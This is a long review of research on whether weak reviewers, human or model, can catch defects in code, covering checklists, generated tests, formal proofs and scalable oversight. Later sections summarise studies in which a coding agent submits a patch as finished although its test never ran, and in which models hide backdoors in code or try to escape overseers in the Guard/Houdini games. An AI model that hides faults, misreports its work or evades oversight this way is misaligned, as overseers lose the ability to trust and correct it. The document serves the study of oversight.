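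This kind of bias can arise without anyone acting improperly, because people who develop a technique probably write better scenarios for it and train readers more thoroughly. Defenders explain the failed replications the same way. But a company that adopts the technique will usually have to manage without its inventors, so outsiders' results are a better guide to what it can expect.

Some later experiments did favour perspectives. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists supporting replications by He and Carver and by Maldonado and colleagues, and an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which 50 trained students detected errors in requirements more effectively with perspectives than with checklists. Some of this support came from insiders, since Carver had studied under Basili, and Basili co-authored the replication by Maldonado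 and colleagues. Pooled results in this field also warrant some suspicion, whichever side they favour. In *Meta-analysis for families of experiments in software engineering*, Kitchenham, Madeyski and Brereton (2019) examined 13 papers from leading journals that each combined at least three experiments, and could reproduce the combined result of only five.

Results from studies comparing plain checklists with no guidance are just as mixed. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading*, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) had students inspect code in an online tool and found no difference between checklist and unguided readers in defects found, effort or false alarms. Braz and colleagues cite another student experiment, by Oladele and Adedayo, in which readers with a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms.

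### When reviewers do not follow the code

Wurzel Gonçalves had earlier led an experiment, published in 2022, on the kind of code review developers do today. An Indian outsourcing company provided 70 Java developers, of whom 67 gave usable data. Most did not regularly review code. Each reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. The small change had three defects, and the two large ones had nine and ten.

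One group worked without guidance, and another had a checklist of 18 questions beside the code. At least one question was relevant to each defect, but none revealed the defect or its location. The third group had the same questions in a guided checklist. Software went through the change class by class and method by method, highlighted a piece of code, showed only the questions that applied to it, and waited until the developer had marked them as checked. It is hard to think of a tool that would raise $a$ more.

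All three groups found few of the defects. On average the developers found 12.5% of those in the small change, 7.5% in one large change and 2.4% in the other, which is about one defect for every four reviewers.

Differences between the groups were small and inconsistent. The guided checklist was associated with a higher detection rate on the small change, while the plain checklist was associated with a higher detection rate and more defects found per minute on the hardest change. After the researchers adjusted for mental effort, stress, working hours and review time, the guided checklist's advantage on the small change disappeared, and its users did worse than developers without guidance on one of the large changes. Several of these results reach only the 10% level of significance, and about one of the 12 comparisons (two kinds of guidance, three changes and two measures of performance) would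 reach that level by chance. The researchers conclude that they can't establish a strong relationship between guidance and performance.

Reviewers using the guided checklist also took half an hour longer on average, and the longer they took, the less usable they found it. The researchers suspect that a fixed sequence suits short reviews but hinders long ones, where people need to move around the code in their own way.

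After each review, the developers answered questions about what the code did. On average, they got 1.2 out of 2 right for the small change, 1.5 out of 4 for the first large change and 1.4 out of 3 for the hardest. The researchers infer that guidance can't improve reviews much if reviewers struggle to understand the change. They had expected guidance to work by reducing mental effort. The plain checklist did reduce it on the hardest change, but on the small change, developers who reported more effort found more defects. A sceptic would have predicted this link between effort and defects found, because working out what code does takes effort.

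Another possible explanation for the results, which the researchers consider, is that the changes were too difficult for these developers. If hardly anyone finds anything, comparing procedures can't show much, and we can't learn from the experiment which kind of guidance suits people who can follow the code. But the low scores are still informative about weak reviewers. Developers with the guided checklist saw a relevant question while the software highlighted the code, and most still missed the defects. The main doubt is whether they considered each question or just clicked through.

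### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Braz and colleagues came closer to separating reviewers who don't know about a vulnerability from those who know but don't think to look for it. They recruited developers online and analyzed data from 150, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. All of them reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which register new users of a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities in the code. If the database returns an error, the program writes the failed query, including the user's email address and password data, to a log file. The program also hashes passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

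Braz and colleagues randomly divided the developers into four groups. They told the first group only to review the code. They told the second that the researchers were interested in security issues, and explained what a vulnerability is. The third group received the same instruction and a checklist of 22 security questions, based on a widely used list from the security organisation OWASP. Two of the questions related to the planted vulnerabilities, and some had nothing to do with the change. The fourth group's checklist had only seven questions, all relevant to the change. A real project would have such a well-fitted list only if somebody had already studied the change closely.

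| Developers who found | No instruction | Security instruction | Instruction and 22 questions | Instruction and 7 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password data in the log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Use of MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that developers given the security instruction were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are successes divided by failures. The three instructed groups together found 54% of the vulnerabilities they could have found, about four and a half times the 12% found by the group without the instruction. That is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instruction.

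Because developers were assigned to groups at random, the groups should have had similar knowledge of MD5. Yet only 21% of the unprompted group reported the problem, against 61% of those who received just the instruction. So roughly two in five developers could recognise the problem but didn't do so in an ordinary review. Some in the unprompted group said they had been concentrating on things like structure and readability, and three said that finding such a vulnerability wasn't their responsibility. These developers lacked only a narrow assignment. Supporters of scoped review can fairly count this result in their favour, and the sceptic's own distinction between looking and recognising explains it.

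The sceptic's case is stronger for the checklists. Neither list produced a significant improvement over the instruction alone. Among developers who missed MD5 despite having a checklist, most of those who gave a reason cited a lack of knowledge. One had considered the choice of algorithm during the review and judged it a good one, much like the reviewer of `set_doses` who looks at the right line and approves it.

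Three other developers said that the list had prompted them to look up more about MD5, and one of them searched the web for how strong the algorithm is. The developer who felt sure that MD5 was fine had no reason to search. So a question can raise $k$ as well as $a$, provided that it makes the reviewer doubt and the answer is easy to look up.

The finding on checklists is less firm than the one on the instruction. With 41 developers in each group, the short list's seven-point advantage on MD5 has a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 28, so the experiment could easily have missed the benefit of a moderately useful checklist. A few developers also admitted that they had ignored the list or read it only after the review. And no group received a checklist without the instruction, so the experiment shows only how much a checklist adds for people who are already looking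 for security problems. For people who aren't, a security checklist might have the same effect as the instruction.

The experiment also leaves open whether a narrow assignment makes reviewers worse in other ways. Braz and colleagues removed other problems from the code as far as they could, to keep the comparison clean, so they couldn't see whether developers who concentrate on security overlook ordinary errors. Every developer reviewed a defective change, so the experiment couldn't measure how often they reject sound changes by mistake.

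## The view that weak reviewers need checks they can run

A reviewer can find the defect in `set_doses` by running the function with `True`, without knowing Python's rules about truth values. The third view generalises from cases like this. It holds that evidence that settles the disputed point makes a weak reviewer reliable, and matters more than the review procedure or, if the reviewer is a model, its size. A defect is hard to recognise only while the reviewer has to work out in their head what the code will do, although someone still has to think of trying `True`.

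### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Someone checking by hand whether 8,633 is prime would try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and wouldn't find a factor until the 24th prime, 89. But if someone else provides the factors, 89 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm in a minute that 8,633 isn't prime. The checker doesn't need to trust the person who provided the factors or know how they were found. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors can take an enormous amount of computing, but a computer can still multiply them in an instant.

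Computer scientists call such evidence a witness or certificate. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that produce a witness with every answer. A separate program, the checker, takes the input, the answer and the witness, and accepts the answer only if the witness proves it correct.

Their first example amounts to dividing a group of people between two rooms so that no two people who quarrel share a room. If the program answers that this is possible, the witness is the division, and the checker goes through the list of quarrels to confirm that each pair is separated. If the program answers that it is impossible, the witness is a ring of an odd number of people, each of whom quarrels with the next. Say Ann quarrels with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ann. Ben can't be in Ann's room and Carla can't be in Ben's, so Carla has to share a room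 with Ann, but they quarrel too. A user can follow this without knowing that every impossible case contains such a ring, or how the program found it. McConnell and colleagues stress that the user may not be able to understand the program, and a weak reviewer is in the same position.

Several methods for checking programs use related ideas. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's work on program checking dealt with ordinary programs, which supply no witness. Translation validation, from 1998, checks each piece of code that a generator produces, without checking the generator itself. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, an untrusted program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker of this kind for small programs that run in an operating system's kernel. Its developers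 proved the checker sound, then tested it on about 64 million deliberately altered certificates, none of which made it crash or hang.

All of these methods need something to check. McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, but they describe finding a good witness as an art, and many problems have no known witness. A patch to a large program rarely comes with evidence as conclusive as a pair of factors. The nearest substitute is usually a test, which runs the program on an example and compares the output with the correct result.

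### Patches that look finished

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) studied how different kinds of evidence affect reviewers weaker than the model whose work they review. The researchers had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, work as a coding agent on 154 issues from ten open-source Python projects. The issues came from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests, with official tests that the agent can't see. Of the 154 attempts, 101 failed those tests: the agent left out required behaviour in 76, broke something that used to work in nine, and changed no code in 16. The researchers allowed the agent only 12 turns per issue, which probably explains part of the high failure rate.

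One issue concerned Django, a framework for building websites. Its `isnull` lookup finds database records that lack a value, and it should accept only `True` or `False`. GPT-5.4 added a guard:

```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

As in `set_doses`, 1 equals `True`, so the number 1 passes the guard. But the patch looks careful. It changes the right place, gives a clear error message and adds a test for exactly this value. That test would have failed and exposed the defect, but it never ran. When the agent tried to run it, the test program found no tests, and the agent finished anyway.

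Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Testimony is whatever the agent wrote, such as its summary or its logs. Structured evidence is material the review system has organised but not checked, such as a list of requirements with notes on what may be missing. Grounded evidence comes from a check the review system ran itself. The researchers showed the `isnull` patch to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and had it vote five times for each kind of input. Given only the issue and the patch, it voted to accept all five times. Given the agent's full record, the majority was undecided. Given structured notes, one of which mentioned that this kind of guard can behave surprisingly for 0 and 1, it voted to reject all five times.

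With such notes, Llama also rejected about three quarters of the sound patches, so that result is not clearly a success for structure. The same general kind of warning appeared for both sound and flawed patches. One correct patch got a warning partly because it edited a test file.

A more specific note can work very well. The researchers took 15 correct patches and deleted a branch of logic from each. With ordinary structured notes, Llama caught 7% of the broken patches and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, caught 53%. When the notes named the missing piece, both caught all 15. As the sceptics would expect, a weak reviewer can use the missing fact once somebody supplies it, but the experiment doesn't show that an automatic system can find it.

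### What a rejection is worth

The main comparison used six reviewer models, each smaller than GPT-5.4 or from an earlier generation. They received structured notes in one condition, and in another they also learned whether the patch had passed the official tests. Guo and colleagues used 32 of the cases to decide whether each reviewer would see the test results with or without unchecked warnings. They then evaluated the reviewers on the other 122 cases, of which 90 were defective and 32 were sound.

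| Reviewer (billions of parameters) | Catch / over-rejection, structured notes | Ratio | Catch / over-rejection, official results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 70% / 75% | 0.93 | 98% / 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32) | 69% / 66% | 1.05 | 96% / 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 43% / 44% | 0.98 | 91% / 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 51% / 41% | 1.24 | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3 (235) | 28% / 19% | 1.47 | 90% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (undisclosed) | 69% / 62% | 1.11 | 100% / 0% |

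The ratio is the catch rate divided by over-rejection, $c/o$. A rejection multiplies the odds that a patch is defective by this ratio. When the ratio is 1, the rejected patches contain the same share of defective ones as the full set.

With structured notes, GPT-4.1 rejected about 62 of the 90 defective patches and 20 of the 32 sound ones. So 76% of the patches it rejected were defective, compared with 74% of all the patches. A reader of such a rejection would learn almost nothing about whether the patch needed fixing. Llama's ratio is below 1, so the patches it rejected were very slightly less likely to be defective than the patches overall. But with only 32 sound patches, small departures from 1 could easily be due to chance.

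Guo and colleagues conclude that a reviewer's size doesn't consistently predict its quality, and point out that Qwen3, the largest model of known size, had the lowest catch rate. But Qwen3 also rejected the fewest sound patches. By the ratio, it was the best of the six and Llama, the smallest, was the worst, with the others in between almost in order of size. The ratios are too rough to establish a trend, and a reviewer that seldom rejects anything tends to get a higher ratio anyway, but the table is still only weak evidence that size doesn't matter. It shows much more clearly that changing the reviewer made less difference than changing the evidence. Going from five votes to eleven also made little difference, changing the share of correct decisions by one to three percentage points on average.

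### Is the reviewer only reading out the answer?

In the last column, the reviewers already had the answer, because the official tests had determined which patches counted as defective. A one-line script that rejects any patch that fails those tests would score 100% and 0%.

Guo and colleagues accept this. They present the condition as an upper bound on what a weak reviewer could do with a reliable check, and note that nobody has the official tests in ordinary use. The condition does show that most weak models can act on a decisive result. That isn't trivial, since Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters still rejected nearly half of the sound patches. Of the 198 mistaken rejections the researchers examined, 173 contradicted the evidence the model cited, typically by claiming that the tests had failed while quoting the line that reported a pass. The model kept doing this after they explicitly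 told it to treat the test results as decisive. Llama made the same mistake on one correct patch in all five votes, apparently because the issue described the old, faulty behaviour at length.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a program should act on decisive results directly, without asking a small model to read them. But then the third view is most convincing in the cases where no reviewer is needed.

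A sceptic can add that the checks still depend on expert understanding, because the tests come from the projects' own developers, who knew what the correct behaviour was. Supporters of the third view can reply that knowledge in this form is unusually useful, because an expert writes the test once and anyone can run it afterwards. Parnas and Weiss's questionnaires also put expert knowledge into a form that others can use, but they still depend on the reviewer's answers.

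Official tests are also an imperfect standard. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* includes case studies of SWE-bench fixes that projects merged and later had to correct. A score of 100% therefore means complete agreement with the tests, and some patches that passed may still be wrong.

### A cascade that makes its own checks

A fairer trial of the third view is whether a review system can produce good checks for itself. Guo and colleagues built one that tries cheap checks first and stops as soon as one of them gives a decision:

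1. If the agent changed no code, reject.
2. Run a static check, which analyses the code without executing it. If it finds an error that the patch caused, such as a name that the patch uses but never defines, reject.
3. Have another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a test from the issue and the patch, with up to three attempts. Run it on the original code first. Unless it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing, discard it and go to step 4. Otherwise run it on the patched code, accept the patch if the test passes, and reject it if the test fails.
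4. If nothing has settled the matter, show Llama the evidence and take a majority of five votes. If the result is "uncertain", abstain.

Without the condition in step 2 that the patch must have caused the error, the static check would have rejected two correct patches during development for problems that already existed. Running each test on the original code has a similar purpose, since a test that already passes there can't show that the patch added anything. In one successful case, uploaded files had inconsistent access permissions. The generated test failed on the original code because a file had the wrong permissions, but passed on the patched code, so the cascade correctly accepted the patch.

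The researchers settled on a design and ran it once on 121 of the 122 held-out cases, having lost the data for one. It caught 76% of the 89 defective patches and wrongly rejected 66% of the 32 sound ones. The first rate is 1.15 times the second, hardly better than the ratio for GPT-4.1 with unchecked notes. On 59 patches by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the design caught 80% of the defective ones and rejected 67% of the sound ones. Gemini also wrote the tests in that run, so the patches and tests may have shared blind spots.

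The patches the cascade accepted were no safer than the rest. It abstained on 13 cases and got a third of the other 108 wrong, which implies it accepted 19 patches, of which about 15 were defective. That is a defect rate of 79%, compared with 74% for all the patches, so the cascade fails by the definition of adequacy used so far.

Step 4, where Llama decided, produced 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. The first three steps decided only 36 cases, and about 15 of those were submissions with no code. The static checks and generated tests therefore settled only about 21 of the 106 patches that changed anything, and the other 85 went to Llama.

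A simple model shows how much depends on that share. Suppose that checks settle a share $g$ of the patches without error, and that the rest go to a reviewer with catch rate $c$ and over-rejection $o$. The whole system then has a catch rate of $g+(1-g)c$ and an over-rejection rate of $(1-g)o$. With Llama's 70% and 75% from the table:

| Share settled by checks | Catch rate | Over-rejection | Ratio |
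|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 60% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 85% | 38% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 97% | 8% | 13 |

The cascade was near the top row. Its rejections would have been much more informative if checks had settled most of the cases, or if it had passed the unsettled ones to a more capable reviewer.

Generated tests were also less conclusive than official ones. When a generated test still failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time, but when the test passed, the patch was sound only 30% of the time. Some asymmetry is expected, because a failure can reveal a specific piece of missing behaviour, while a pass shows only that one example works. For one Django issue, the generated test covered only one of several required changes, so the patch passed it but failed the official tests.

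Both percentages should be compared with the base rate, which was about 70% defective and 30% sound among patches that changed any code. Against that base rate, a passing test left the odds of a defect unchanged, and a failing test roughly doubled them. Neither percentage is precise, because together they rest on only about 21 decisions. Some failing tests were wrong because they were too strict. One rejected the project's official solution as well as the agent's patch.

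The main obstacle was the quality of the tests. Guo and colleagues had suspected that technical problems were keeping good tests from running, but rerunning 18 failed tests in more faithful copies of the projects' environments produced no additional decisions. Better tooling and automatic repair raised the number of cases that tests decided only from 13 to 16 of 32. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and a current model would probably write better tests, so these results are a better guide to where such a system fails than to how well one could perform now.

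A reviewer that has tools may not use them. In a small trial, GPT-4.1 could read files, search the project and run code before deciding. It decided 55% of 40 held-out cases and was wrong on 36% of those decisions. The cascade was wrong on 46% of its decisions in the same sample, though it decided more cases. GPT-4.1 issued fewer than one command per case on average, so it mostly judged by reading.

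### How far machine-checked proofs reach

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only one example. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that people should stop reviewing AI-written code and have the AI prove the code correct. It doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because a small, verified proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. In McConnell's terms, the proof is a witness supplied by an untrusted program, which here is the model.

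This can work very well in mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took experts months to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote a 13-million-line version in 11 days. That version is in a language that a computer can check, so nobody has to read it to trust the result.

The same approach has spread to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, short programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), the system compiles a library and its fuzz test into one program for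 RISC-V, a family of processors, and turns the test's expected outcome into a formal statement. Claude then writes a proof of the statement, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checks it.

Claude proved for 239 fuzz tests that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. It also found hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, the proofs come to about 180 million lines. A machine can check them reliably, which a person working by hand could not do.

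The proofs cover exactly what the formal statement covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. *Pre-QED* shows that a proof based on a fuzz test covers one way of using a library and can hold even if the library has bugs. The model of the computer also omits some things, including multiple threads and hardware faults.

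The function `mean_reading` from the first section illustrates the gap. An attempt to prove that it never commits a memory error would fail, exposing the overrun. It would not expose the lost fraction, because returning 3 when the mean is 3.5 doesn't crash the program. It might also miss the division by zero. An ordinary desktop processor stops the program when it divides a whole number by zero, but a RISC-V processor returns −1, which is what the specification requires when every sensor has failed. The proof could therefore be valid for RISC-V even though the same source code crashes on a desktop.

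To catch the lost fraction, someone has to state formally that the function returns the exact mean. Published standards sometimes provide such a statement. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the format's public specification. Most software has no comparable specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break implicit rules about how a program should behave and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to notice the rule and write it down before a check for such a bug can exist.

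When a model writes both the formal statement and its proof, the statement may be wrong without anyone noticing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into formal language. The researchers supplied a deliberately false step, that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). One model translated it with $x$ as a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the translated statement is true only because its condition is never met, and a proof checker would accept a proof of it.

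Such errors seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company and so have an interest in the matter, cite an agent whose formal statements passed the computer's checks 89.5% of the time but expressed the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles argues that the definitions and the model of the machine need outside review, though the proofs do not.

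Supporters of the third view have a good answer to part of this, which is that a person can review one rule for generating formal statements instead of reviewing every statement. Theorem's *lf-lean* makes this argument, and the fuzz-test project did something similar by applying the same no-crash property to all 239 programs. A formal statement is also usually much shorter than the code or the proof, which should make it easier to review. But judging whether it captures what people want again requires understanding, and weak reviewers may not be good at it. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

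## Does procedure help less able reviewers most?

If a procedure can replace skill, less able reviewers should gain most from it, and the gap between them and better reviewers should narrow. The sceptic's model predicts that better reviewers will gain more and the gap will widen. In the earlier example of a procedure that directed attention perfectly, both reviewers' detection rates more than tripled, but the gap widened from 21 percentage points to 70. To tell the two accounts apart, an experiment has to measure reviewers of different ability both with and without the procedure, and few experiments do.

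### Experience among human inspectors

Basili and colleagues found only a weak link between the NASA developers' experience and their results with perspectives. No correlation exceeded 0.35, and some of the less experienced developers seemed to apply the technique better. This is thin evidence that the procedure made up for inexperience. With 12 readers, as in the pilot, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. Basili and colleagues also report the correlation only for perspectives. If experience made just as little difference under the usual technique, the weak link doesn't show that perspectives made up for inexperience.

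The developers' comments suggest that less experienced people followed the procedure more closely, while those with more experience tended to fall back on their old habits. One of the less experienced people liked having a single perspective because "I get confused trying to wear all the hats". If experts don't use a procedure, it will appear to help novices most, even if it would have helped the experts just as much.

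Experts may also be right to resist. *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* (Carver, 2003) reports some indication from earlier data that inexperienced inspectors needed a more detailed procedure, while too much detail reduced the number of defects that experienced inspectors found. Carver treated this as a hypothesis that still needed testing. If it is correct, a detailed procedure would narrow the gap partly by making the better reviewers worse.

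*The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques* (McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues, 2009) compared 36 students with 26 professional developers. Each person reviewed about 200 lines of Java containing 14 planted defects, using one of three techniques. The first was a checklist. The second was use-case reading, in which the reviewer makes up scenarios from use cases (descriptions of how people use the system) and traces each scenario through a diagram of the calls between the system's parts. Whenever the trace reaches the code under review, the reviewer checks that the code does what the scenario requires. The third, usage-based reading, adds a ranking of the use cases so that the reviewer starts with the most important ones.

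| Average per person | Checklist | Use-case | Usage-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, students | 3.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Defects found, professionals | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| False alarms, students | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False alarms, professionals | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Professionals found significantly more defects than students and raised significantly fewer false alarms, but the differences between techniques were not significant in either group. The gap in defects found was 2.4 with the checklist, 2.7 with use-case reading and 1.8 with usage-based reading. McMeekin and colleagues did not test whether the gap depended on the technique, but their standard deviations imply a standard error of about 1.7 defects for the difference between the widest and narrowest gaps, so that difference could well be chance. Every group also had guidance, so we can't tell from the experiment how much any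 of the procedures helped. Porter and Votta did include unguided readers, and scenarios raised detection by about as many points among their professionals as among the students, so the gap between the groups stayed about the same.

Comments from McMeekin's participants show why a procedure may not be enough. Students found the checklist easy to follow, but professionals found it restrictive and thought it drew their attention to the program's structure rather than its purpose. The professionals who used it still found the most defects on average. Nobody was allowed to run the code, and some professionals asked for test data to help them focus their effort, but no student did. Knowing which evidence to ask for seems to be part of the skill that students lacked, so weak reviewers may need more than checks they can run.

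### Working memory and other abilities

Experience is only a rough measure of ability. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli used a more specific measure, the capacity to hold information in mind while working on something else. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to the text editor jEdit. Forty-five of them also took a memory test that required remembering letters while doing arithmetic.

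Developers with better working memory found more delocalised defects, which a reviewer can recognise only by combining information from several places in the program. An example is a call that passes two arguments in the wrong order, when the correct order appears in another file. The rank correlation was a modest 0.24, and it was almost exactly zero for defects visible in one place. Success correlated more strongly with time spent reviewing than with working memory, at 0.44 for delocalised defects.

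If memory limits a reviewer, a procedure that reduces the amount to remember should help people with poor memory most. Baum and colleagues tested this by varying whether the parts of a large code change appeared in an order that kept related code together or scattered it. Keeping related code together gave no significant improvement. Developers with below-average memory mostly did better with it, as predicted, but there were too few of them to draw a conclusion.

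Baum's experiment also gives an idea of how much reviewers differ without a procedure. Wurzel Gonçalves's later experiment with 67 outsourcing developers seems to have used the same three code changes, since the program and the numbers of defects match. Baum's developers had no checklist and found 59% of the defects in the small change and about 35% in each large one, while the outsourcing developers, most of whom had guidance, never averaged more than 12.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Baum's participants were volunteers with a chance of a cash prize, and 42 of the 92 who submitted the first review did not finish. Even so, the difference between the two groups is many times larger than any difference between the kinds of guidance Wurzel Gonçalves compared.

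The effect of extra help can also depend on the reviewer's ability. In *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026) had 38 students check requirements against a checklist, once with only the text and once with a diagram as well. Students who scored high on both working memory and the ability to rotate shapes in their heads were worse at finding problems when they had the diagram, but better at explaining the ones they found. The result for finding problems has a p-value of 0.077, which counts as significant only because the study used a threshold of 0.1. Nearly all the students also scored close to the maximum on rotation, so a few of them may account for the pattern.

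### When the author is more capable than the reviewer

None of the inspection experiments discussed so far varied the ability of the author. Everyone in an experiment reviewed the same documents, with defects that occurred naturally or were planted by the researchers. These experiments can show what happens when the reviewer gets weaker and the work stays the same, but not what happens when the author gets stronger, which is the central question for AI oversight. A more capable author probably makes fewer of the mistakes that a weak reviewer would recognise, so a larger share of the remaining defects will be difficult to spot.

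Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied both sides. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", who oversees, and a "Houdini", who tries to get past the Guard, and rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

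With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

Each model gets two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to the model's general ability $g$, for which they use its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume that skill at the game stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum $g_1$, then rises in a straight line, and stops rising at $g_2$:

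$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is how many points of skill at a game a model gains for each point of general ability. Researchers checked this relationship on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever says 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings levelled off once they found the best strategy, saying 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Anyone who knows those five numbers and starts first will win, so a procedure can replace skill completely in this game, but nobody has found such a rule for code review.

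An invented example shows how much the slope matters. Suppose the Guard is 100 points better at the game when the two sides have equal general ability, and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability. If each of those points adds one point to the Houdini's skill at the game, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 64% to 15%. If each adds half a point, it falls to 36%. In the half-point case, a procedure worth a fixed 100 points to the Guard would raise its chance to 50%, but if the Houdini gained another 200 points of general ability, that chance would fall back to 36%. A procedure that helps enough at one gap may therefore not help enough at a larger one.

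Engels and colleagues found that general ability affected performance very differently across their four games. In Debate, where two models argue opposite answers and a third judges, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, where one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it, general ability helped the hider much more than the inspector. But more capable hiders succeeded more often only because more of their faults worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of less capable hiders.

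Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini was 400 points ahead in general ability. They let each trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then became the next overseer, and chose the number of steps that worked best. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, in which an AI tries to escape from a company. Even the Debate figure is poor, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

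These numbers are extrapolated from fitted lines, not measured by running the chains, and they concern a model that is trying to deceive the overseer. A reviewer should do better than these figures suggest when the author makes honest mistakes, because such an author doesn't choose the mistakes that are hardest to see. Engels and colleagues also did not compare review procedures. General ability is an imperfect guide to skill at reviewing, as Guo and colleagues argued after finding that a reviewer's size did not consistently predict its quality.

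### Rejecting the work and knowing what is wrong

A reviewer can reject a flawed piece of work without understanding the flaw. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected sets of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with experts' notes on the errors. They asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to judge each solution and name any error. The table gives the best model's results on four of the sets. The verdict score (F1) is high only if the model accepts most of the correct solutions and few of the flawed ones.

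| | Verdict (F1) | Named the error, best model | Named the error, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | not tested |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |

GPT-4o gave verdicts on the science questions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at naming the errors. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed this weakness. The hardest set consisted of arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the faulty reasoning in 40% of them and the human experts in 26%, although the experts often disagreed about what was wrong.

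Recchia and colleagues also gave o3, the best model on the science questions, the correct solution to compare with the flawed one. It then named the first error 79% of the time, up from 69%. Missing knowledge seems to explain some of the failures, as the sceptic would expect. Some of the rest may be disagreements about which error comes first. The experiment varied the reviewer but not the procedure, so it can't show whether a weak model would have gained more from guidance than a strong one.

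### Giving the same help to weak and strong reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, came closer to the comparison this question requires. They selected 30 competition problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve and asked 11 expert programmers, some of them programming olympiad medallists, and 19 less expert ones to repair its programs. In one condition, people got the program as written. In another, they got a version that GPT-4 had split into small functions, each with a description of its task. GPT-4 had first seen examples of which splits had helped people before.

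Wen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 to judge whether GPT-4's programs were correct, with and without the split.

| | Without the split | With the split | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, repairing | 30.0% | 63.3% | 33.3 | 48% |
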